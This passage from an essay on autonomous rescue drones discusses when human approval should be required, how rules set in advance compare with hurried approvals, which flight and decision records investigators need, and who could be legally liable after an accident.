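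Without these conditions, the operator can become what Elish has called a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for failures that many others helped cause. The records can make this worse if they contain only "operator approved", because an investigator then sees a human decision but not the uncertain score or the 30 other requests in the queue. Longo's report is a review of other research, so it explains how this could happen at a disaster but can't show how often it does.

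Human approval takes time, and people may die during the delay. If a fleet found 100 swimmers in difficulty, and a two-minute wait for approval lowered each one's chance of survival by ten percentage points, requiring approval would lead to ten more deaths on average. If approval only prevented the drones from dropping a few flotation devices beside driftwood mistaken for swimmers, they should release the devices without waiting.

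A rule written in advance may also be more carefully thought out than a hurried approval, because the people writing it can consult doctors, pilots and residents, test it in simulations and spend weeks debating it. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that people can exercise control this way before a morally sensitive situation arises, including when events will move too quickly for anyone to intervene.

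Their experiment also reveals a weakness in the reply. Participants first stated how age, sex, marital status and profession should affect the choice between similar patients, but their answers had no detectable relationship with the decisions they later made. The researchers suspect that their abstract questions were a poor way to find out what people valued. A service that asks its officers to rank survivors in a questionnaire could have the same problem, so it should let them work through realistic incidents before turning their answers into code.

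Longo accepts much of this reply. The report allows software to handle navigation, mapping and search within limits, without a person directing every drone movement. It reserves rescue priorities, acceptable risks to responders and exceptional cases for human judgement. The harder disagreement is about cases where rescue priorities must be decided urgently, such as when there are two swimmers and one flotation device. In those cases, a rule set in advance seems better than a two-minute wait, provided someone has openly taken responsibility for the rule.

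### What an investigator needs

After an accident, an investigator has to reconstruct both what the fleet did and what people could have known at the time. That requires at least these records:

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The original image, reading or call, its score, and the threshold | Whether the alarm was real and the rules allowed a launch |
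| Map | Each drone's map before and after every merge, with labelled observations | Whether an error made the fleet abandon the right place |
| Plan | Tasks, bids, routes and forbidden areas, including every change | Why each drone was where it was |
| Alerts shown | The supervisor's screen, including any uncertainty, and how long each alert was visible | Whether the supervisor had a fair chance to act |
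| Human inputs | Every approval, veto, override and radio order, with the person's role and reasons | Who decided what |
| Software version | The model, settings and launch rules, and who approved them | Whether the service had tested the software that flew |

If logging starts at launch, there will be no record of a victim whose signal the software rejected. The service therefore needs to keep rejected signals, at least long enough for a missing person's family to ask questions. Each drone should transmit copies of its log during the flight, because a crash or fire may destroy the original. The clocks on the drone and at the control station also have to agree. If the drone's clock is ten seconds behind, an investigator may conclude that a veto came too late when it arrived before the drop.

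Longo distinguishes between failures caused by incompetence or overload, culpable violations, and reasonable disagreements about the rules. An officer who missed an alert among 30 others needs a smaller workload, while one who switched off the alerts to avoid interruptions may deserve discipline. The log has to be detailed enough to distinguish these cases.

### Who could be liable

Moral responsibility and legal liability can fall on different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, including knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A fire service might therefore have to compensate an injured walker even if nobody committed a crime.

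Depending on the country's law and the contracts, an injured person could have a claim against:

- the remote pilot, for skipping the checks before launch or ignoring a clear alert;
- the incident commander, for approving a drop where a crew was known to be working;
- the fire service, for a careless launch rule, too few staff or inadequate testing;
- the manufacturer, for defective software or a misleading account of what it could detect;
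- a contractor, for failing to pass on an order to recall the fleet.

Peter Akemann's guilty plea after the Palisades collision offers little guidance on drones that launch themselves, because he launched and flew his drone himself. His case doesn't settle whether a pilot who had four seconds to cancel a launch is liable for the flight, or whether a fire chief who approved a rule in spring is liable for a collision in August. It also doesn't settle who is liable if the manufacturer changed the smoke model in July without telling the chief.
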